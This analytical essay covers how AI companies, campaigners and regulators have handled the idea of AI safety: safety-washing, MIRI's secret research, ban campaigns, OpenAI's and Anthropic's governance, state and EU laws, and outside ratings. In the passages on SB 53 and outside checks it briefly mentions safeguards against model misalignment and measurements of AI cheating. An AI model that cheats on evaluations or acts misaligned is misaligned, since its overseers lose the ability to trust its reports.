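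By early 2023, contributors to forums on AI safety and effective altruism were also warning about "safety-washing". They expected companies to choose whichever idea of safety suited them, to count making chatbots inoffensive as safety work, and to publicize safety teams that had little power. Some readers objected that people could use the accusation against anyone who disagreed with them, because nobody knows the right approach to AI safety, whereas outsiders can measure a factory's emissions. Researchers later found a way to check part of the charge by comparing safety benchmarks with capability scores.

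| Date | Warning | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Drawing attention to a danger can increase it (Bostrom) | The warning helped bring founders and money to new laboratories, but most of these people hoped to prevent harm | Partly right |
| 2011 | A leader who hurries can pull rivals along (Bostrom, on weapons) | ChatGPT led Google and Chinese companies to spend more on language models | Right |
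| 2015 | Competition for speed is crowding out every other value (Alexander) | OpenAI hurried ChatGPT out, but developers still test models and sometimes delay them | Partly right |
| 2015 | AI may leap from animal to superhuman level in weeks (Alexander, following Bostrom) | Language models improved over several years | Wrong so far |
| 2016 | Sharing science may leave the winner no room for safety (Bostrom) | The race tightened, but leading developers still use safeguards | Partly right |
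| 2017 | OpenAI's results will help create competitors (forum post) | The GPT-3 papers showed other companies what to try | Right |
| 2023 | Companies will present convenient work as safety (forums) | Google DeepMind reported a bias score that tracks capability, though nobody showed an intent to mislead | Partly right |

These scores are generous, because several warnings were only about what *might* happen, and people remember the warnings that came true. Even so, the writers did better at predicting how competitors would behave than how the technology would develop. Alexander correctly expected that, after a few basic discoveries, researchers could make AI much smarter largely by making it bigger, but so far he has been wrong about how suddenly this would happen.

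His story also didn't anticipate competitors like OpenAI's founders, who entered the race partly because they worried about AI destroying humanity. Dr. Amoral is by definition someone who doesn't worry about that.

### MIRI's secret research

MIRI tried silence, but only about its research. In the institute's *2018 Update* (2018), Nate Soares, then its executive director, announced that MIRI would keep most results internal unless it decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit. Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) described MIRI as the first organization to stop publishing all its findings openly. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director and later a co-founder of Anthropic, thought the step useful, if only because it would provide data on what happens when a research group does this.

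MIRI wanted a basic theory of how to align an AI, and Soares could not predict whether such a theory would also help people build more powerful AI. He thought it might resemble either interval arithmetic or probability theory. Ordinary computer arithmetic gives a single rounded answer, while interval arithmetic gives lower and upper bounds on the true answer. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so a discovery of that kind would be safe to publish. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a photograph on its own, but it was central to how researchers discovered machine learning. It could take many years to find out which one a theory of alignment resembled.

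Soares also expected secrecy to help people think. He and other researchers had noticed themselves shying away from ideas whose consequences they had not yet checked, and they reported thinking more freely at closed retreats. He doubted that outsiders were missing much, since the ideas were still half-formed. He compared them to the journals of the physicist Michael Faraday, which were far less useful to other scientists than the equations James Clerk Maxwell later produced. But he acknowledged that secrecy would make it harder for people elsewhere working on the same problems to collaborate.

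Two years later, Soares wrote in MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020) that the secret research he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether it had failed because MIRI had carried it out badly, because the subject was too hard or because the underlying theory was wrong. Most of MIRI's other research stayed secret by default.

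In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, a MIRI employee gave a personal view of a secret research push that they dated to 2020 and 2021, calling it "absolutely the right bet" but saying it had "resulted in (essentially) nothing". The employee thought much better of MIRI's Agent Foundations work, which used mathematics to study how an ideal agent would reason, and many of whose ideas had become basic to wider discussions of the subject. The comparison is a little unfair because the secret research could hardly influence people who had never seen it.

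There is no public evidence that anything MIRI withheld helped a company build more powerful AI. But this doesn't show that the policy prevented harm, because a research program that failed may have had nothing dangerous to leak. The policy also made MIRI harder to judge. In the same discussion, a reader asked for a list of MIRI's projects and their costs, and suggested that withholding most of its work was a poor way to raise money from the public. The employee replied that fear of speeding up AI was not why MIRI didn't publish such lists, and that MIRI preferred donors who would support varied experiments without needing each one fully justified.

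Keeping MIRI's theorems secret could not have prevented the reversals described in earlier sections. Altman and Musk relied on the public warning, which was in bookshops by 2014, when they decided that advanced AI was dangerous and that they should build it before Google.

### New names for the same worry

People who worry about extinction have also tried renaming their subject. After "AI safety" and then "alignment" came to cover many other concerns, some researchers proposed "AI existential safety" for the original worry. They wanted to keep "alignment" for Christiano's narrower question of what an AI is trying to do.

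The new name makes it harder to assume that solving alignment would be enough to prevent extinction, since an obedient AI could still serve a murderous owner. It also leaves the term "AI safety" free for people with a fair claim to it. A researcher who finds the arguments about extinction flimsy, and works on dangerous errors in medical software, is making AI safer, and nobody should have to accuse that researcher of safetywashing.

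The main objection is that people who want to benefit from any successful name will stretch its meaning. Speakers are likely to shorten "AI existential safety" to "AI safety", which would bring back the old confusion. "Catastrophic risk" could easily come to include accidents that kill dozens of people rather than millions. The name "AI-don't-kill-everyone-ism", which some people jokingly use for their cause, would be hard to stretch, but few ministries would use it officially.

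The objection gained support when Trump used "superintelligence", by then a famous word, to mean AI in general. "Existential safety" has kept its meaning so far, but companies and governments seldom use the term, so we can't yet tell whether it would keep that meaning if they adopted it.

A precise name can help people who are trying to understand each other, but it does little against a company that benefits from being misunderstood, because the company can keep using the older word.

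### Demands too plain to reverse

After its research failed, MIRI decided to speak more openly. In *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update*, its chief executive, Malo Bourgon (2024), explained why the institute now put policy and public communication ahead of research. Yudkowsky's March 2023 article in *Time*, which called for a worldwide halt to large training runs, had been the magazine's most visited page for a week. Later that year, Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer opened a forum in the US Senate by asking the guests how likely they thought AI was to lead to doom. Bourgon still thought policy work "very unlikely to save us", but every other plan he knew of looked worse. One reader predicted that MIRI would gain little political influence and succeed only in discouraging technical researchers.

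Yudkowsky and Soares directly answer the argument for building first in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. That argument depends on a difference between careful and careless builders, but "anyone" includes both. A founder who cites the book as a reason to start a laboratory contradicts its title.

In its appeal for donations, MIRI (2025) called the launch a success, reporting that the book was a *New York Times* bestseller, that Bourgon had testified to the Canadian House of Commons, and that there had been many conversations with policymakers. The employee who had described the failed research push called the book "a slam dunk". This suggests that people paid attention, though the evidence comes from an organization that was raising money at the time. It doesn't show that any government or laboratory changed course because of the book.

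Such a plain demand is hard to reverse but easy to reject, because readers have to accept a very strong claim. In the same fundraising discussion, a critic quoted Clara Collier's review of the book in *Asterisk* magazine. Collier complained that the authors had reached their conclusions before modern AI existed and kept them when the technology changed, although today's models learn from human writing and may absorb human values from it. The MIRI employee answered that the argument had never depended on how engineers build the machine, and that training a system without understanding it makes alignment harder. Another critic observed that "hard to make safe" is a much weaker claim than "will kill everyone". A reader who accepts only the weaker claim can still conclude that careful people should build AI before careless ones do.

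A government could also apply the demand selectively, citing the book to justify blocking a rival's laboratories while finding reasons to spare its own. This would invert the aim of Yudkowsky and Soares, who want a halt that applies to everyone, and the book's title alone would not prevent it.

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute organized a short public statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The statement is easier to accept than the book's title, because people can sign it without believing that disaster is nearly certain. But companies that want to build superintelligence employ many of the scientists whose agreement would count towards lifting the ban. The requirement for public support is a useful second check. The statement also depends on the word "superintelligence".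 Now that the American government uses that word for AI in general, opponents can more easily portray the proposal as a ban on chatbots.

Later campaigns have reached more people, partly by asking for less. The groups that endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, the Congress of Christian Leaders, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Progressive Democrats of America. *Say No To Reckless AI*, a campaign page, demands a ban on superintelligence much like the one in the 2025 statement, and other measures such as an off-switch for powerful systems. But the short pledge beside the signature form calls only for governments and companies to protect human dignity, hold powerful AI companies accountable and invest in technology that improves people's lives. It doesn't mention superintelligence, and a laboratory racing to build it could agree to most of the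 pledge.

Team Human, led by online video creators who together have more than 300 million subscribers, asks in *Keep Humans in Control of AI* for "a global slowdown through international agreements". This request is still clear and may be easier to achieve than a ban, but it doesn't specify how large the slowdown must be, so a government could claim to have met it with a modest agreement. These campaigns have weakened the demand without reversing it, and their organizers may have chosen to do so to build a larger coalition.

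In September 2026 campaigners were still asking for the ban. Andrea Miotti (2026), in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can*, urged governments not to wait for "another warning shot". A day later Anthony Aguirre (2026), in *Statement*, responded for the Future of Life Institute to world leaders' calls at the United Nations to rein in the race. He welcomed their calls for "pacing, coordination, and capacity-building", all of which a company can support while it keeps building, but wanted practical solutions.

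## Whether charters, boards, laws and outside checks hold an idea in place

Even when a demand is unambiguous, someone has to act if a company or government ignores it. Charters, boards, laws and certification schemes are attempts to decide in advance who that will be. How well they work depends on who decides that a company has betrayed the idea, who can enforce that decision, and what they stand to lose by enforcing it.

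### OpenAI's promise to help a rival

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI accepted a "primary fiduciary duty" to humanity. It was concerned that late-stage AGI development might become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions", so it committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. It would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

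This promise resembles the advice of Armstrong and colleagues, who wanted rival teams to merge. But OpenAI alone would judge whether a rival was close, was careful and had the right values, and the charter gave outsiders no way to enforce the promise.

Suppose OpenAI gave a rival a 60 per cent chance of building AGI within two years and gave itself 70 per cent. The rival would meet the charter's suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reply that it expected to get there first, and it could keep avoiding the commitment to stop for as long as it believed it was ahead. OpenAI also wrote in the charter that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to address AGI's impact on society, which was an argument for continuing.

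*Planning for AGI and beyond* (OpenAI, 2023) still cited the promise as a safeguard, along with a cap on what OpenAI's shareholders could earn. OpenAI removed the cap in its 2025 restructuring. The principles it published in April 2026 omit the promise, according to *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026). OpenAI now expects to work with governments and other developers to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further". That same month, Anthropic's valuation drew level with OpenAI's, so a rival that described itself as safety-conscious had become a plausible winner, which is the situation the promise was meant for.

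OpenAI also rewrote its mission statement six times in nine years, by one count (Gioino 2026, *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*). *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison 2026) shows that in 2024 the company deleted the word "safely" and almost everything else except the aim of ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". This is weak evidence about OpenAI's conduct, because a company can delete a word and still do the work. But a vaguer mission gives a director or a judge less to hold the company to.

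### The dismissal of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board was unusually powerful on paper. It ran a nonprofit that controlled the commercial arm, and its independent directors held no shares. On November 17, 2023, it dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He returned four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board (*As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, Stokel-Walker, 2026).

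The episode shows what happened when directors with clear legal authority did something that the staff and investors opposed. An independent review later found that the directors acted because of a breakdown in trust, not concern about AI safety, so the episode doesn't show what would happen if a board tried to stop a dangerous model.

After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, more than 700 of the company's about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Many employees had been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at around $86 billion, and they had good reason to think the deal would collapse without Altman. Microsoft had no seat on the board, but OpenAI depended on its money and computers.

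A made-up example shows how this can defeat a conscientious board. Suppose the directors think that the chief executive's plans carry a 20 per cent risk of disaster and that a successor would lower it to 10 per cent. If the staff follow the old chief executive to a company with no such board, the risk will be 25 per cent. If *q* is the probability that they leave, the risk after a dismissal is

10(1 − *q*) + 25*q* = 10 + 15*q* per cent

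This is below 20 per cent only if *q* is less than two-thirds. The same directors could be right to dismiss a chief executive on Friday and to take him back on Tuesday, after seeing how many people signed the letter. They still have the same legal power, but it is much less useful than it seemed.

### The restructuring and the trial

OpenAI's need for capital also created pressure to change its structure. Investors who put in $6.6 billion in October 2024 could ask for their money back if OpenAI did not restructure within two years. A $40 billion round led by SoftBank in 2025 could shrink to $20 billion if OpenAI had not restructured by the end of that year. OpenAI had at first planned to take control away from the nonprofit, which would have kept a stake and spent the proceeds on charity.

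OpenAI first had to satisfy the attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities. After talks with them and public objections from former employees and others, it announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in control. In October it turned the business into a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose against profit. The nonprofit, now the OpenAI Foundation, kept 26 per cent of the shares and the right to appoint and remove every director.

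OpenAI also signed a memorandum with California's attorney general that lets the foundation's Safety and Security Committee halt a model's release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. It requires the company's directors to consider only the mission, not shareholders' profits, on questions of safety and security. These commitments are far stronger than the 2018 promise because OpenAI made them to a public official who can go to court.

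The committee still has to be willing to use its power. Stokel-Walker quotes Ellen Aprill, an expert on nonprofit law, who considers the settlement better than the earlier plan. But many of the foundation's directors also sit on the business's board, and she says "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, sits only on the foundation's board. Paul Christiano, who developed RLHF, joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and observes the commercial board without a vote. Ordinarily, Altman or someone he designates decides whether a model is safe enough to release.

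Musk sued in 2024 to enforce OpenAI's original mission, alleging that it had broken its commitment to remain a nonprofit. He asked the court to undo the for-profit structure and redirect $150 billion to a charitable trust. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony, the jury took two hours to find that he had sued too late, as Goldman (2026) reports in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and neither judge nor jury ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

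Time limits of this kind work better against a sudden betrayal than a gradual one. OpenAI changed in steps, adding a commercial arm in 2019, taking much more money from Microsoft in 2023 and adopting a new legal structure in 2025. Someone who sues over the first step may have little harm to show, but by the last step the time limit may have been running for years. Musk was also an awkward defender of the mission because he owned a competing laboratory. Few people can afford such a lawsuit, and those who can are likely to have interests of their own.

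### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic tried to give the power to intervene to people with no financial interest in the company. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) argued that ordinary company law makes directors answer only to shareholders, although AI could greatly harm or benefit people who own no shares. The trust's five trustees hold a special share, called Class T, that lets them elect some of the directors. Anthropic promised that they would elect a majority within four years.

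*Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Morley, Berger and Simmerman, 2023), written by the lawyers who designed the trust, explains who can enforce its terms. Anthropic can, and so can groups of shareholders who have held enough stock for long enough, but the public, which the trust exists to benefit, can't. A large enough majority of shareholders could also change the trust without the trustees' consent, which Anthropic called a "failsafe" for an experimental design. The trustees can ask Anthropic for information, but the company may withhold some kinds, such as confidential customer data.

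Anthropic did not say how large the majority had to be. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argued that nobody could judge the trust without knowing this and urged Anthropic to publish the agreement. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the forum writer loops (2026) wrote that the agreement was still private as of October 7, 2026.

By then the trust had the right to elect four of Anthropic's seven directors. But one of the four had resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three chosen by shareholders, including Dario Amodei, who as chief executive could usually break a tie. The trust therefore went at least four months without the majority it was entitled to elect, although the trustees could have filled the seat themselves.

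### What the stock market listing changed

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026. Before that, its founders had no extra voting power, as The Information reported in *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. They now hold a single Class F share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on general matters, however many shares Anthropic sells. The trust's share has no expiry date, but according to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, the founders' share lapses if for 90 days fewer than three of the seven founders remain in the company that holds it.

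| | Just before the listing | After the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Trust | Elects four of seven directors | Elects four of seven directors |
| Founders | No extra votes | 50.1 per cent of general votes, enough to elect the other three directors |
| Other shareholders | Elect three directors, with the founders voting as ordinary shareholders | Share the remaining 49.9 per cent |
| Amazon, Google and other partners with Class N shares | No general vote | No general vote |

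The listing therefore took power from outside investors and left the trust's main right unchanged. An investor who wanted Anthropic to spend less on safety could not outvote the founders. But Mowshowitz concludes from the prospectus that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. If so, the trust gives the mission good protection from impatient shareholders but little from the people who run the company.

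The trustees have changed too. Christiano was one of the original five. Only one of them remains, the chair, Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a global health organization. The others are now the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, the physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank. One seat is empty. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". These trustees may be able to spot a dishonest executive, but it's less clear that they would recognize a weak argument that a model is safe.

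The trust has no authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI (2026) notes in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. Kevin Frazier, a law professor quoted by Stokel-Walker, found nothing in the prospectus that gives the board the final decision on releasing a dangerous model. Anthropic's safety policy partly fills this gap by requiring the board and the trust to approve some risk reports, but the company can rewrite that policy.

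The trustees would lose no money by electing directors who favored a pause, but Anthropic would. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company has roughly $900 billion in commitments, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Of that, $70.7 billion falls due in the year after September 30, 2026, or about $5.9 billion a month. The $117 billion that Anthropic expects to keep from the share sales would cover these payments for about 20 months without any revenue, if they stayed level and Anthropic had no other costs. For now, the listing has made a pause easier to afford. But it has also given thousands of employees shares whose price they can check every day, and OpenAI's employees were defending a share sale when they opposed their board in 2023.

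Public benefit law adds a further, modest check. Under Delaware law, shareholders can sue if directors fail to balance profit against the public purpose. In a private company they need 2 per cent of the shares, which at Anthropic's offer price of $83 would have been worth about $28 billion. In a listed company, $2 million worth is enough. The listing has therefore made it possible to sue with a much smaller shareholding. Winning is no easier, because courts defer to directors who make an informed decision and have no personal stake in it. The experts interviewed in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) also think that Anthropic has wide leeway to decide what counts as a benefit. Only shareholders can sue, and they have more reason to complain about too much caution than about too little.

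### Laws that enforce a company's own promises

Three sets of rules now make frontier safety frameworks, once voluntary, a legal duty. Two are state laws, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The third is the EU's Code of Practice, which developers can choose to follow to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act, as amended | EU Code and AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
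| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
| Main targets | Developers with over $500 million in revenue and a model trained with over 10²⁶ operations | Much the same | Models that pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| Framework | Publish it and follow it | Publish it and follow it | Write it, follow it and give it to the EU's AI Office |
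| Serious incidents | Report within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | Report within 72 hours | Report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| Largest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 3 per cent of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 makes decoupling illegal, so a large developer that publishes one policy and follows another can be fined. The law also protects employees who report a catastrophic danger. But the developer still chooses its own thresholds and tests, and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold. It can also change the policy, even to remove a promise to pause, provided that it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

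That gives a cautious lawyer a reason to advise against ambitious promises. Anthropic dealt with this in December 2025 by publishing a compliance framework for the California law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it described as voluntary. Two months later it removed the promise to pause from the Responsible Scaling Policy.

In June 2025, New York's legislature passed a bill that prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $30 million for repeat violations. Governor Kathy Hochul agreed to sign it after lawmakers accepted amendments that removed the prohibition, cut the fines to a tenth of their original size, and brought the bill close to California's weaker law.

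The EU Code goes further by requiring developers to decide in advance how much risk is acceptable and to release a model only if they judge its risks to be below that level. They must justify this judgment to the AI Office and usually have to bring in outside evaluators. Developers still set that level themselves, but an official with access to the evidence can challenge it. Under the AI Act, the European Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. Meta refused to sign the Code but is still subject to the Act.

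The size of the fines also matters. At Anthropic's rate of sales in the first half of 2026, a $1 million fine would equal about 16 minutes of revenue, and a fine of 3 per cent of a year's revenue would be about $1 billion.

The laws have hardly been tested. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable in cybersecurity, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required safeguards against misalignment that the company had not put in place. OpenAI replied that the framework required these safeguards only if a model could also act on its own for long periods, and that it would clarify the ambiguous wording. No fine seems to have followed, and none is known under the EU rules. The state laws may not survive in their present form, since President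 Trump ordered the Justice Department in December 2025 to challenge state AI laws in court.

### How organizations shape the laws that govern them

OpenAI wrote the rule it was accused of breaking and then explained what the rule meant. The sociologist Lauren Edelman spent decades studying how this happens in employment discrimination law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibited American employers from discriminating but said little about what they had to do to comply. Employers responded with things that looked like compliance, such as equal opportunity offices, written policies and internal complaint procedures.

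Personnel managers and lawyers told one another that these arrangements would protect a company in court, though at first few rulings supported this. As more companies adopted the arrangements, people came to see them as a normal part of obeying the law. Judges then began to treat having them as evidence that an employer had not discriminated, often without asking whether they worked. In 1998 the Supreme Court gave employers a defence in some harassment cases if they had a reasonable complaint procedure that the employee had failed to use. Edelman called this process legal endogeneity, meaning that the content of the law comes partly from the organizations it regulates.

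A 2011 study by Edelman and colleagues of about 1,000 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999 found that judges became more likely over time to defer to employers' own structures. They deferred most when the plaintiff had little power and when the case depended on something about the employer that a judge could not observe directly.

The theory's last point fits AI well, because nobody can directly observe whether a model is safe. AI law has also skipped the early stages. Employers took decades to persuade courts that their procedures amounted to compliance, whereas California's lawmakers started with documents that companies had already written and required the companies to follow them. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) warns of "symbolic compliance" in AI and describes organizations that carry out risk management as an end in itself. In one example, Boeing told regulators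 that a new system on the 737 MAX was safe because a similar one had worked on a military tanker. The two systems differed in ways that Boeing had not explained to pilots, and fatal crashes followed.

AI law may not go the same way. Judges have barely begun to interpret it, and the EU's AI Office has technical staff who can question a company's tests. A law that only requires disclosure may also have been the best available in 2025, when officials knew less than the developers about how to test a model.

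Such structures can work, however. Alexandra Kalev, Frank Dobbin and Erin Kelly studied 708 American workplaces over three decades and found in 2006 that diversity training had done little to get more women and Black people into management. Employers who made a specific person or committee responsible for results had done better. By that standard, a safety officer who can delay a release is more useful than a long framework. Kroll and colleagues likewise recommend senior safety posts and rewards for "pathologically critical thinkers".

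### Grades for AI companies

Outside groups can rate a company without its permission. The Future of Life Institute asks a panel of experts to grade AI companies for its AI Safety Index. In July 2025 the best grade among seven companies was Anthropic's C+. In December, when the index covered eight companies, Anthropic and OpenAI both got a C+, and for the second time no company got better than a D for existential safety. SaferAI, a French nonprofit that rates companies' risk management, gave no company more than 35 per cent in 2025.

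These ratings keep attention on the original worry, which few company documents do. But a company loses little by ignoring them, and the top-ranked company can advertise its position even when every grade is poor. The institute that publishes them also campaigns against superintelligence, so a company with a bad grade can call the judges biased. Graders also depend on what companies disclose. The average score on Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, partly because the 2025 edition was harder to score well on.

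An average can also hide a low grade. Suppose a company gets 3 points, a B, in five subjects and 1 point, a D, in existential safety. Its average is 16/6, or about 2.7, a B−. A reader who sees only the overall grade won't know that the company did badly in the subject the originators cared about most.

In 2026 outsiders also produced narrower checks, including Gray Swan's measurements of cheating and METR's review of Anthropic's claims about automated research. These are harder to dismiss because they concern specific behavior or claims. But METR needed confidential data, which Anthropic could have refused to share.

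### How fair trade and B Corp labels were stretched

Product labels have a longer record than AI ratings, and a company that breaks a label's rules can lose the right to use it. The first fair trade label appeared on coffee in the Netherlands in 1988. It guaranteed a minimum price to cooperatives of small farmers, whom its founders wanted to protect from large buyers and plantations.

The label needed those large buyers to help more farmers, which gave the buyers influence over its rules. In 2011 the American certifier, Fair Trade USA, announced that it was leaving the international system to certify coffee from plantations, arguing that workers there were poor too. In 2012 the sociologist Daniel Jaffee described this as the outcome of a long co-optation, in which companies that bought a small part of their coffee on fair trade terms gained a large say in the standards.

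Fairtrade's rules could also weaken without anyone changing them. Christopher Bacon calculated that the minimum price for coffee lost about 41 per cent of its real value between 1988 and 2008 because it did not keep up with inflation. An AI capability threshold could weaken in a similar way if models improve and the tests for it stay the same. Buyers could also leave Fairtrade, as the British supermarket Sainsbury's did for its own-brand tea in 2017, when it replaced the Fairtrade mark with its own "Fairly Traded" scheme.

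Fair trade still delivered higher prices, the part of its promise that people could check most easily. Raluca Dragusanu and colleagues found that certified coffee producers in Costa Rica earned higher prices, but that farm owners gained the most and hired workers gained little.

B Lab, an American nonprofit, certifies companies as B Corps if they meet standards for their treatment of workers, communities and the environment. For years a company needed 80 points out of about 200 and could earn them in almost any combination. High marks for recycling could make up for weak protection of workers, just as a good grade for disclosure can make up for a D in existential safety. B Lab certified Nespresso in 2022 despite complaints about labor conditions on farms that supplied it. In 2025 the soap company Dr. Bronner's, which had one of the highest scores of any B Corp, gave up its certification to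 protest the admission of multinationals.

B Lab changed its standards that year, and companies must now meet minimum requirements in each of seven areas. It had already shown it could enforce its rules in 2022, when the brewer BrewDog lost its certification after former employees complained about how it treated staff. But companies can also choose to leave. Etsy, an online marketplace, was a B Corp when it listed its shares in 2015. Two years later, under pressure from investors, it replaced its chief executive and let the certification lapse instead of becoming a public benefit corporation. Anthropic's founders have protected themselves against that kind of pressure, but B Lab can't enforce its standards on a company that is willing to give up its certification.

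### The defences compared

The attorneys general have the best record in the table below. They could block something OpenAI badly wanted, and they had little to lose by refusing.

| Defence | Who can enforce it | Record | Weak point |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's promise to assist a rival | OpenAI | No known use, and absent from the 2026 principles | The company decides when it applies |
| OpenAI's nonprofit board | Its directors | Dismissed Altman and lost him for four days | Staff and investors can leave |
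| Supervision of charities | State attorneys general | Kept the nonprofit in control in 2025 | Strongest while the company needs approval |
| Musk's lawsuit | The courts | Dismissed as too late, with the mission undecided | Gradual change can outlast the time limit |
| Anthropic's trust | Trustees, through the directors they elect | Four of seven seats, but one stood empty for months | Founders and employees can overrule it |
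| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | State officials | One public complaint, no known fine | Companies write the rules they must follow |
| EU Code and AI Act | European Commission | Power to fine since August 2026, no known use | Companies set the acceptable level of risk |
| Independent ratings | Nobody | Low grades for existential safety in 2025 | Companies can ignore them or quote the average |
| Fair trade and B Corp labels | The certifier | Some real gains, and BrewDog's removal | The certifier needs large members, who can leave |
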